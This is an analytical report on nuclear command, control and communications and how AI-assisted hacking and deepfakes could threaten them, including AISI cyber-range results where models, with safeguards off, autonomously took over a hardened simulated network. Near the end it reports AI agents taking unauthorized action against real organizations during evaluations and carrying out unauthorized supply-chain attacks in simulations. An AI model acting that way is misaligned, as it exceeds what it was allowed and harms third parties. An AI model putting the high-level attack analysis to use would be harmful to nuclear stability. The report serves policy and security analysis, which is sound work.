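# AI-assisted cyber intrusion and deepfakes against nuclear command and control

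## How nuclear forces are warned, commanded and controlled

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors and links that a state uses to warn, order and restrain its nuclear forces. In the United States, it ranges from infrared satellites to the officers who turn the launch keys. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Engineers designed much of this equipment during the Cold War, with Soviet bombers and missiles in mind. A newer worry is that hackers using AI might break in and block a message or make a working sensor report something false. Another is deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired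 US general Shanahan lists faked crisis statements by leaders among the ways an adversary could mislead those who make nuclear decisions. How much harm intrusions or deepfakes could do depends on where false information could enter the chain of warning and command, and on who would be there to catch it.

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the five functions into which the Pentagon divides NC3. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about forces and events. Planning produces the attack options. Decision-making covers the review and consultation before any order, and force direction carries out the order, including an order to stop. Force management keeps crews and weapons ready. The hardware consists mainly of sensors, command posts, communication links, and the missiles, submarines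 and bombers that receive the orders.

### From the first signal to the launch crews

In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) uses official documents and interviews with former officials to reconstruct what would happen if Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States. Satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines, and ground stations would pass the data to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Analysts at NORAD and Strategic Command would tell their commanders how confident they were that an attack was under way.

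Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then search for the same missiles in mid-flight. Radar and infrared sensing depend on different physics, so a fault or natural effect that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. According to Hays (2026) in *On the Precipice*, the Defense Department issued guidance on such cross-checks after false warnings of Soviet attack in 1979 and 1980. However, the radars need time to find their targets, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president under pressure might order a launch before they do.

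While the assessment goes on, duty officers bring more and more senior people into a secure conference and, if the evidence holds up, the president. The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options, and the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may also be on the line. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reports that in exercises and in real incidents, some involving North Korean missiles, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

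The president alone then decides. Neither military leaders nor Congress can overrule the order, as the Congressional Research Service explains in a companion primer on launch authority. The president can choose a prepared option from the briefcase that a military aide carries, ask for a new plan if time allows, or wait.

The next step is authentication, which proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it. It happens twice. First, the president reads out a code from a personal card so that the officers in the command center know who is speaking. The officers then turn the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Second, the launch crews compare codes in that message with codes from their own safes. Blair notes that the codes in the launch order belong to the Pentagon command center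 and its alternates, and that the president never holds them. This matters for forgery because a match shows the crews only that the order came from a command center, and they have to assume that the president authorized it.

| Stage | Approximate time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Almost at once | Knight-Boyle |
| Analysts report, officials confer and the president joins | Within minutes, at the fastest | Knight-Boyle |
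| Radars detect the missiles in flight | About 10 minutes after launch | Knight-Boyle |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | As little as 30 seconds | Blair |
| The president weighs the options | Under 10 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| The command center authenticates and sends the order | 1 to 2 minutes | Knight-Boyle; Blair |
| Crews fire missiles from silos | About 2 minutes after they receive the order | Knight-Boyle |
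| Crews fire missiles from submarines | About 15 minutes after they receive the order | Knight-Boyle |
| Missiles fly from Russia to the United States | About 30 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| Missiles fly from submarines near the US coast | About 15 minutes | Congressional Research Service |

The time left for the president to decide is the least certain of these figures because it depends on how long the other stages take. Blair puts it at six minutes or less in some high-threat situations. Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, allows at most two or three minutes because he assumes that establishing that the attack is real takes much of the half hour. A 1975 RAND study published by the National Security Archive (2019) found that silo missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Subtracting those seven minutes and the ten before radar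 confirmation from a thirty-minute flight leaves roughly thirteen minutes for the rest of the conference, the briefing and the decision. If the attack comes from a submarine close to the coast, roughly eight minutes remain for everything, including detection.

These deadlines apply only if a president wants to launch before the incoming warheads land. Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks in other crises.

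### Always and never

Two demands shape every part of this chain, which Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to launch or detonate one without that order, whether by accident or on purpose. Specialists also call the "always" demand positive control and the "never" demand negative control.

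Safeguards against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons can also block authorized use. Most US nuclear weapons carry a permissive action link, an electronic lock that opens only to the right code. The lock stops a thief or a rogue officer, but it would also stop a loyal crew if an attack had killed everyone able to send the code. Planners can get around that by predelegation, which means giving subordinate commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Retaliation then no longer depends on one person in Washington, but more people could start a nuclear war by mistake.

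American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan extensively predelegated authority to use nuclear weapons, according to Blair, but the practice was largely over by the early 1990s. The last formal case that Knight-Boyle found ended in 1992. Until then, the commander of NORAD could use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend US or Canadian territory, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Submarine crews who had lost contact with their commanders were still physically able to launch until 1997. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits.

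Better warning and communications made that retreat practical. With reliable links, a state can have more of both the "always" and the "never", but it comes to depend on those links. Once one person holds the authority, an intruder who cuts the president off threatens the "always", and one who could pass off a false order as genuine threatens the "never".

The launch rules for silo missiles also have to prevent unauthorized launches while keeping launch possible after an attack. Five crews of two officers each watch over a squadron of 50 missiles. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys, which guards against one officer acting alone. But two crews' votes are enough to launch the missiles, so an attack that killed three crews would not prevent a launch. The launch would also go ahead if all six officers in the other three crews refused.

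### Waiting, or launching on warning

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. It requires weapons that survive the attack and a surviving way to order their use. Submarines hidden at sea provide most of the surviving weapons. To preserve command, the United States keeps aircraft that can serve as command posts if fixed command centers are lost. One type can relay orders to submerged submarines through a long trailing antenna and launch the silo missiles itself.

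Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Secure second-strike forces support it, because a first strike gains little if the victim can still retaliate. But a leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate has a reason to fire early, and an opponent who suspects this has a reason to fire even earlier. Shanahan applies the argument to AI that could reliably find submarines or mobile missile launchers. Such tracking could weaken a state's confidence that its forces would survive, even without destroying any of them.

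Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. It is one way to deal with the vulnerability of silos and command centers. US planners wrote the option into their war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and Blair (2007) described both the American and the Russian systems as geared to it. Lewis calls this "launch under attack", but Hays uses that term for launching after the first detonations and "ride out" for waiting until the attack is over. US plans contain elements of all three options, and officials leave adversaries uncertain which one a president would choose.

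Critics and defenders of prompt launch disagree about how much the option constrains a president. Blair quotes Lee Butler, a former head of US strategic forces, who said that planners had built a process strongly biased toward launching before the first warhead arrived. President Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on the option, but Blair wrote in 2018 that exercises still rehearsed a rushed launch. Defenders, whose case the Congressional Research Service summarizes, reply that a president can always wait for better information and that today's leaders are unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack.

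The historical record doesn't establish how a president would respond to a false alarm. According to Blair, no Cold War false alarm reached a president. He adds that in the decade or so before 2018, presidents received word more than once of ambiguous threats in progress. None of them launched, which is mildly reassuring, though the worst case would involve an apparent attack by a large nuclear power in the middle of a war.

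### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental use

Nuclear use is deliberate when leaders knowingly choose it for a military or political purpose. The American bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 is the only wartime example.

Inadvertent nuclear use grows out of a conventional war. One side attacks a target for ordinary military reasons, without intending or foreseeing the effect on the opponent's nuclear forces, and the opponent responds with nuclear weapons. For example, an enemy might disable a US communications satellite to cut off troops in the field. Because some of these satellites also carry nuclear orders, US leaders might conclude that a nuclear attack was beginning.

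Accidental use results from a technical fault, a human error or an unauthorized act. In 1979 a training tape at NORAD produced a false warning of a Soviet attack, and US nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert. If a president had launched in response, the war would have been an accident, even though the president had full authority to give the order. An intruder who deliberately planted the same false warning could cause the same kind of launch, in which a leader chooses to fire because of a mistaken belief that an attack is under way.

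### How other states differ

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and according to *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein 2019), all of them face the question of how tightly to concentrate authority at the top. Far more is public about the United States than about the other eight, and some of what follows relies on official statements that outsiders cannot check.

In France, only the president may order nuclear use, and in Britain, only the prime minister may. Russia's president shares the means of sending an order with the defense minister and the chief of the general staff, and outside analysts disagree about whether he needs either of them to send one. India and Pakistan assign the decision to councils led by their prime ministers, and Pakistan's council also includes military chiefs. In China, authority runs through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

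Nuclear-armed states differ widely in their warning sensors. The United States and Russia each have both satellites and radars. China long planned to retaliate only after an attack and had little need for early warning, but the US Defense Department has reported that China is building the sensors for launch on warning. India and Pakistan have no comparable network, and missiles between them would arrive within minutes. Leaders with only one kind of sensor cannot compare two independent sources, so false data from that sensor can reach them more easily.

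Each British prime minister delegates through "letters of last resort" to the captains of the country's missile submarines, with instructions in case all communications are lost. Hays found no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. North Korea has gone further, at least on paper, with a 2022 law that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the system that commands its nuclear forces.

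## What a cyber intrusion could do to a nuclear command network

An intruder inside a nuclear command network could spy on it, block it or make it report false information. Each of these kinds of hacking would look different to the victim and might lead the victim to a different conclusion.

### Spying, blocking and false reports

Successful spying copies information without disrupting the network or alerting the victim, so the danger begins when the victim finds the intruder. Lindsay (2019) explains in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that intruders use the same methods to get into a system whether they aim to watch it or wreck it, and may be able to add a destructive component later. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, began as reconnaissance. A state that finds foreign code in its command network therefore can't easily tell what the code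 is for. The motive might even be defensive, since a government that confirms its rival can retaliate has more reason to be careful. But the victim would probably assume the worst, and in a crisis it might conclude that an attack was about to begin.

Blocking means stopping messages or data from getting through. The victim usually notices, because screens go blank or crews stop answering, but at first a broken part and an enemy attack can look the same. Leaders who conclude it is an attack may fear losing the ability to retaliate and decide to fire while they can. Lindsay points out that this would not be strictly rational, because a side that discovers it is weaker than it thought has a better reason to negotiate, but he allows that frightened people short of time may not see it that way.

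Data manipulation is an intrusion that leaves a system running but makes it report false information. The system could show nonexistent missiles or hide real ones. A victim that doesn't notice will act on the false information. Even if the victim discovers the deception, its operators may stop trusting accurate readings afterward.

An attacker cannot always control which of these effects an intrusion has. Chatham House's *Legal Implications of Attacking Dual-use C3 Systems* gives the example of an intruder who means only to change some settings but damages the hardware by making it overheat.

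### The missiles that went silent in 2010

On October 23, 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. A malfunction caused the outage, but the episode gives some idea of what crews would see if an attacker blocked the network.

The squadron's launch centers regularly query each missile electronically about its condition. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that these queries had fallen out of step and jammed the line. VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*, which draws on Air Force emails, reports and transcripts of phone calls, traces the fault to a circuit card that a maintenance worker had installed about ten hours earlier and that had come loose by a sixteenth of an inch. The Air Force had twice before briefly lost the ability to monitor a whole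 squadron, in June and August 1998.

During the outage, staff could tell that the missiles were still in their silos but not whether someone had started a countdown, and without contact they could not have stopped one. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) quotes an Air Force spokesman who said that the public had never been in danger. The Independent reported that the Air Force said it had never lost the ability to launch. Blair, a former launch officer, disagreed in a 2017 essay, which Gulf News reprinted as *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*. He wrote that the crews could not have fired the missiles on a president's order. Both accounts could be true, because the United States also has aircraft that can launch silo missiles.

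President Obama then ordered an investigation into whether a hacker could break into the arsenal. Investigators finished an 88-page report in December 2011. Blair, citing officials involved in the work, wrote that hackers could have used internet connections at the silos to shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have taken days or weeks to repair. Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel and one of the report's co-authors, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". VICE News describes the missile system as having no internet connection, which is hard to reconcile with Blair's account. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the report, which was still secret when VICE News wrote about it in 2017.

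Nobody in 2010 mistook the outage for the start of a war, but it happened on an ordinary night in peacetime, with no other warning at the same time. The outage lasted 45 minutes, longer than the roughly half hour a Russian missile needs to reach the United States. In a crisis, leaders might have had to decide what the outage meant before technicians could explain it.

### Which parts of the network are exposed

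How much damage an intrusion could do depends partly on how the network is built. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that most writing on the subject has neglected this. A network consists of nodes, such as satellites or command posts, and the links between them. A node with many links is a hub. Schneider uses percolation theory, the branch of network science that studies how networks break down as they lose nodes or links. The internet has so many small nodes and alternative routes that it can lose many of them and still work, but a network with a few big hubs and few routes can collapse after a handful of losses.

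States have sensible reasons to build centralized networks, even though these are fragile. Centralization is more efficient and makes it easier to control who can send an order, which matters a great deal for nuclear weapons.

Schneider's other variable is entanglement, the sharing of systems between nuclear and conventional forces, or other ties that let a conventional war threaten nuclear forces. She combines the two in a table with four cells:

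- **A few large hubs, separate from conventional forces.** This design carries the highest chance of deliberate nuclear use. The attacker knows which network it is hitting and can be fairly sure that a hit will cripple it, so striking first looks more attractive.
- **A few large hubs, shared with conventional forces.** Here inadvertent use is the main danger, because an enemy in a conventional war has good military reasons to attack the hubs.
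- **Many small nodes, shared with conventional forces.** Accidental use is the main danger. No single node is a tempting target, but the system is so complicated that an attack or a fault can have effects that nobody expected.
- **Many small nodes, separate from conventional forces.** This is the design most resilient to cyberattack, and also the least efficient and most expensive.

She derives these hypotheses from network theory, and there are no cases of cyber-induced nuclear use to test them on. She then applies them to the parts of a real nuclear force.

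**Sensors** are hard to attack effectively. A modern state collects information from many kinds of satellites, aircraft and ground stations, and an intruder would need a separate exploit (a way to use a weakness) for each kind. Disabling one would do little harm because the others would fill the gap, and false data from one would stand out against the rest. Schneider makes exceptions for a sensor that is the only source of some early warning and for large numbers of sensors from a single vendor, which might share a weakness. The first exception is important because her account of overlapping sensors fits intelligence-gathering in general better than missile warning, for which even the United States relies on infrared satellites and radars at a few sites.

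**Data-processing hubs** worry her more. The sensors send their data to a few centers, where software combines it. An attacker could go after a center's power or cooling, which she thinks the most capable states could manage, but backup equipment would soon restore service, so this would mainly help someone planning to strike soon after. Cutting or tapping the lines in and out is very difficult and often requires physical access. An attacker could also alter the data, which she expects to become easier as more of it travels by wireless links. A state that could blind an opponent's hubs might be tempted into a disarming first strike. Fear of being blinded might also lead a state to put its forces on alert or predelegate launch authority, and either step makes an accident more likely.

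A breach in late 2026 shows that intruders can get into large military data hubs. The Straits Times' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an intrusion into a cloud service that hosts scores of Air Force applications, including one that combines air defense radar and other data from across North America. According to one of the report's sources, the intruders reached the part of the system that administers the rest. Reuters could not establish who they were, how far they got or whether they took anything. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the breach did not affect any mission-critical or classified system. Neither report describes Cloud One as part of NC3, so the case is evidence about such hubs, not about nuclear command itself.

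**Weapons** also form a network, in Schneider's view, and it has become sparser since the Cold War. Arms control and rising costs have left the United States and Russia with fewer missiles, aircraft and submarines, so each loss matters more. Attacking one type of aircraft or submarine requires methods made for that type, which are slow and expensive to develop. A flaw shared by a whole class would be worth the effort, and a state without a nuclear advantage might be especially tempted to exploit it. Corrupting components inside the weapons through the supply chain would be the hardest approach and would take many years. Schneider thinks a state with that kind of access to many weapons might feel confident enough to strike first. She considers it more likely, though, that an attack on a single bomber or missile already on alert would confuse its crew, who would have to decide quickly whether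 the errors meant war.

**Command nodes** are the few places that can issue a legitimate order. They have few links, and losing them could bring down the whole network. States accept that fragility to keep tight control. Schneider rates these nodes as the hardest targets and the least likely to fall to a cyberattack. She also thinks access to them would give an attacker the greatest incentive to use nuclear weapons deliberately.

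**Communication links** differ in how easily an attacker can interfere with them. To interfere with a radio relay, an attacker has to be within range and usually has to defeat encryption. Satellite links are somewhat easier targets because many of their ground stations are fixed. Cables are the most secure, at least on a state's own territory, but a commander who cannot reach a connection point cannot use them. Making people doubt all the links matters more than breaking one. Many links also carry conventional traffic, which adds a risk of inadvertent nuclear use.

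### Is false data the worst case?

Schneider concludes that cyberattacks on trust in data are the most dangerous kind. Yet in the same article she also ranks attacks on the weapons themselves first, and elsewhere attacks on command nodes. Separating likelihood from harm reconciles these rankings. A successful attack on a command node would do more harm, but she expects almost all such attacks to fail, whereas she thinks attacks on data have a real chance of working. Her conclusion is then about overall risk, and it holds only if intruders can plant false data without great difficulty and the people who receive it are likely to do something disastrous.

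Nuclear warning systems normally check satellite and radar data against each other. But if an intruder altered both streams after they reached the same processing center, the two sensors would seem to agree, and this safeguard would make the false warning more convincing.

Schneider also argues from experience in *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview. As a young officer in South Korea in the early 2000s, she watched a screen for signs of a North Korean invasion. When something seemed to be moving south, a more experienced colleague could tell her which sensors tended to malfunction at that time of day, so she could ignore that signal and still trust the others. With today's many sensors, she says, she would have to believe all of them or none.

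The record of false alarms is evidence against Schneider's view. Lindsay counts hundreds if not thousands of them in the history of nuclear command, some during crises, and none led to a launch. He leaves open whether good organization or luck explains this. Schneider accepts that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspect a cyberattack.

She told her interviewers that she had begun this work convinced that uncertainty would be the main route to war. In her wargames, however, confusion about cyberattacks slowed players down, while having a cyber weapon made them more confident. She now thinks nuclear use is more likely when an attacker feels certain about an opponent's weak points.

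If she is right about that, her ranking needs a qualification. Doubt seems to make people hesitate, so data manipulation is much more dangerous when the victim believes the false data than when the victim detects or suspects the manipulation. Schneider worries that AI tools will add to this danger because they present their output so confidently.

Lindsay lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation and judges only four of them plausible. The one he fears most is the "cyber commitment problem", which does not depend on false data. In this scenario, one state secretly gains the ability to disable its opponent's command network. It can't use this as a threat, because the opponent would find the weakness and fix it. The attacker bargains hard because it believes it would win a war, and the victim refuses to give way because it still believes it can retaliate. Each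 side acts sensibly on what it knows, but no settlement satisfies both. Clear thinking would help in most of the other 20 scenarios but not in this one, although Lindsay concedes that the required access would be very hard to get.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Schneider's, which is that false data is probably the worst threat when it enters at a hub during a crisis and nobody notices. A secret ability to block the network could be just as dangerous, and there isn't enough evidence to rank the two.

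### Getting in and staying in

Both dangers depend on whether anyone can get that kind of access. Americans have worried about it since at least 1983, when the film *WarGames* showed a teenager breaking into a military computer and nearly starting a world war. President Reagan saw the film and, according to Hays, reportedly asked his advisers pointed questions about the real systems. In 1984 he issued a directive on the security of government computers. Lindsay says the film "allegedly" led to the directive, and Schneider credits the film with prompting the first study of cyber vulnerabilities in the Defense Department. The directive shows that officials were concerned, but it isn't evidence that anyone had broken in.

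No successful cyberattack on any state's NC3 has been publicly documented. Stuxnet hit an enrichment plant, and the interference with North Korean weapons that journalists have attributed to the United States concerned missiles. Blair's essay describes a closer call in the mid-1990s, when the Pentagon found a hole in its defenses that could have let outsiders take over a radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy responded by requiring crews to verify any unexpected order through a second source. Blair learned of this from interviews with military officers, and he does not report that anyone used the weakness. The lack of documented attacks is only limited reassurance, since successful spies and embarrassed victims have little reason to go public.

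Lindsay thinks such an intrusion would be difficult. Attackers would need long reconnaissance and expert knowledge of the target state's equipment. They would have to rehearse, because commanders want assurance that the operation will work, and predict how the target's operators would cope when something went wrong. Once inside, they would need to monitor the intrusion and update their code undetected, and they would need other intelligence sources to learn whether the victim had noticed. Well-funded agencies spent years on Stuxnet, and its target was a fuel plant rather than a working deterrent.

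An attacker can also lose access, because the victim may repair the weakness or switch to equipment and procedures that it keeps in reserve for war, perhaps just when the attacker wants to act. Lindsay infers that few states would attempt an intrusion. Anyone who tampers with a nuclear command network needs some protection in case the attempt fails, so he expects the attackers to be other nuclear powers. He thinks terrorists and other non-state groups are unlikely to have much capability. The most dangerous pairing, in his view, is a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defenses facing a strong nuclear power with good hackers, as with North Korea and the United States.

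The main reply is that the command system is changing. Lindsay wrote in 2019, before AI models became good at finding software flaws, and much of the US system was old then. In 2017 some launch centers still used eight-inch floppy disks. The United States is now replacing analog equipment with digital. Hays says this will make the system faster and more resilient but will also bring new weaknesses in software, radio links and supply chains. When the chair of an Air Force advisory board said that future nuclear systems would be "network-connected", VICE News asked nearly a dozen independent experts about the remark, and all of them found it troubling. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told the reporters that nobody can fully protect a networked device. A Pentagon report from the same year advised against networking new nuclear systems by default. Jack Weinstein, the general then responsible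 for the Air Force's nuclear policy, said he was not concerned.

Keeping a system off the internet makes an intrusion harder but not impossible. Experts believe Stuxnet reached its isolated target on an infected USB stick. Blair also worries about the supply chain. The United States buys much of the hardware and software for its critical networks from commercial suppliers, and someone could tamper with a product before the military installs it. An insider could also let an attacker in, knowingly or not.

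Old equipment has its own problems. The Government Accountability Office found in 2016 that one Pentagon command system cost about $75 million a year to maintain, largely because manufacturers no longer made the parts. Newer technology soon loses manufacturer support too. The Royal Navy put a version of Windows XP on its missile submarines in 2008, and Microsoft stopped issuing security updates for that system six years later. Lindsay notes that modernization can also strengthen defenses through better authentication and automatic checks for corrupted data.

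The reply weakens Lindsay's argument most on the difficulty of gaining access. More software and more suppliers mean more possible openings, and a single opening may be enough for spying or a brief disruption. But to plant a false attack warning that experienced officers would believe, an intruder would still have to know what a real warning looks like on that system and which other sources the officers would check. So Schneider may be right that access is getting easier, even if manipulating data remains hard.

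Modernization could also make faults harder to diagnose. Andrew Futter, a British specialist in nuclear cybersecurity, told VICE News that future command staff may not understand how their own systems work. The 2010 fault was a loose card, which technicians found and pushed back in. In a more complex system, the same kind of fault might take longer to find, and until then the crews would not know whether they were under attack.

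## What AI changes for attackers and defenders of such networks

Lindsay expects few states to attempt such an intrusion, largely because it takes experts a long time. AI can now do part of that work quickly and cheaply, and how much this matters depends on which part. The attacker has to study the target, find a weakness, get in, move through the network toward the machines that matter, and stay hidden. An attacker who wants more than information then has to interfere with how the network operates.

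### Where AI saves time and skill

Studying a target mostly means gathering and sorting information, which language models do well. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued an alert about AI and hacking. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the agencies expect AI to intensify existing methods, including reconnaissance, more than to replace them with new ones. But faster reading only helps with documents the attacker has, and most of what an attacker would want to know about a nuclear command network is secret, whereas much of the useful information about a company is public.

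The search for weaknesses has become much faster. According to *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

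*Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case closer to nuclear systems. It cites a US official who said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker. The exercise leaves open whether an outsider could reach those systems.

Most of the known AI break-ins have needed little ingenuity. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The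 agency found that the attackers were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new weaknesses. A well-maintained military network should have fewer of these weaknesses.

Moving through a network used to require a skilled team, and the test results in the next part show how much that has changed. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at finding flaws and attacking networks, but only about as good at staying hidden, succeeding at evasion tasks roughly half the time.

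An attacker who wants to cause a specific effect has to understand the machinery connected to the network, and general hacking skill helps less with this. Even so, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 tries.

An attacker who hands these stages to AI also gives up some control over where the intrusion goes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber evaluation. In later simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Hypothetically, an intelligence service might send an agent to map an opponent's conventional network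 and learn afterward that it had also entered a nuclear one. If the opponent found the code, it would have little reason to believe that the intrusion was an accident.

### The December 2026 test

AISI measures AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from its hardest range so far, which simulates a well-secured company network. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the models to find, but the builders planted none in this one.

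| Reported | Range | Model | Completed attacks | Median time and cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones (small, weakly defended network) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not given | AISI |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy (hardened network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | AISI |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours, $429 | Constantin |
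| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 | Constantin |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish even the easier range. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in AISI's tests, while the next best model averaged 16. Within eight months, the best models went from usually failing against a weak network to always succeeding against a strong one.

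To succeed, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. These abilities matter for attacks on unfamiliar targets. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded the revised trend.

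The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, nobody defended the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended.

The missing safeguards matter least for nuclear command, because the likely attackers are states, and a state may be able to get a model without safeguards. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a report that the US National Security Agency was already using Mythos to attack, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. Access can also end abruptly. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 later that month, when the White House imposed limits.

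The absence of defenders and the extra starting access matter much more, because they concern the stages where a nuclear network should be strongest.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, its highest level of concern, and AISI believes its results support the rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The Zero Energy result fits the second criterion well, but it is weaker evidence for the first because it comes from a single simulated network.

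### From a company network to a nuclear one

It is tempting to reason that if AI can take over a hardened company network for $168, a nuclear command network can't be far behind. For an attack that plants a believable false warning, that argument needs all of these premises:

1. An AI model can find its own way through a well-secured network.
2. The attacker can get the model, or code it has written, into the nuclear network.
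3. Skills that work on ordinary business software also work on specialized military equipment.
4. The intrusion can escape the notice of people who are watching for it, and last until a crisis.
5. The attacker can be confident of the effect without having rehearsed on the real target.

The December test shows that models can navigate a simulated network of this kind on their own, but it gives only partial evidence about the rest.

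AISI's cyber ranges start after the attacker has gained initial access, so they largely don't test whether AI can get into an isolated network. Even with better reasoning, an AI attacker still needs an insider or a tampered product to get in. AI could make the supply-chain route easier, because it can search many suppliers' software for flaws at low cost. It helps much less with recruiting an insider who has access to a command center. Isolation therefore remains a real barrier, but its strength depends on how much commercial software the military brings into the isolated network.

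Unfamiliar equipment looks like a weaker barrier than it did in 2019. An attacker whose model can experiment and build its own tools has less need of a specialist who already knows the system, and the success on the industrial control range also suggests this. But attackers can run such experiments only if they have stolen a program or bought the same component. Otherwise they must guess. The US modernization program may help attackers, since new systems that share software with the civilian world will be more like the systems on which models already do well.

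AISI noted in July that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model could fail and try again. On a guarded network, each failed attempt gives defenders a chance to notice the intrusion, and Irregular's evasion results give no sign that the newest models have become much stealthier. A network could still be poorly guarded, and nobody outside the governments concerned knows how closely they watch theirs.

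However, attackers may have less need for access that lasts until a crisis if AI can find a new way in within hours or days. This could also ease Lindsay's "cyber commitment problem", in which an attacker can't reveal its advantage without losing it. A state that could quickly replace a lost exploit would be freer to use the threat of an attack in bargaining. The other side would then know about its own weakness, which would remove one cause of miscalculation but also give it a lasting reason to fear for its deterrent.

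AI can assemble scattered public facts about a secret system and could help an attacker build a mock-up to practice on. The mock-up would be only as accurate as the intelligence behind it. More computing power cannot reveal a procedure that a state has never used outside its own exercises, or how a particular watch officer would react to an odd reading.

All twelve test runs succeeded, but if the runs were independent, that record is still statistically compatible (at the usual 95% confidence level) with a true success rate as low as about 78%. That rate would be good enough for a criminal, but a government planning to disable an opponent's nuclear forces would have to consider what happens if up to about 22% of attempts fail. The tests were also run on a network without defenders.

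Less ambitious attacks have fewer requirements. A spy doesn't have to know exactly how operators would respond to false data, and someone who wants to cause a short outage doesn't have to stay hidden afterward. AI will therefore probably increase the risk of spying and disruption, which are also dangerous in a crisis, before it increases the risk of a convincing false attack warning.

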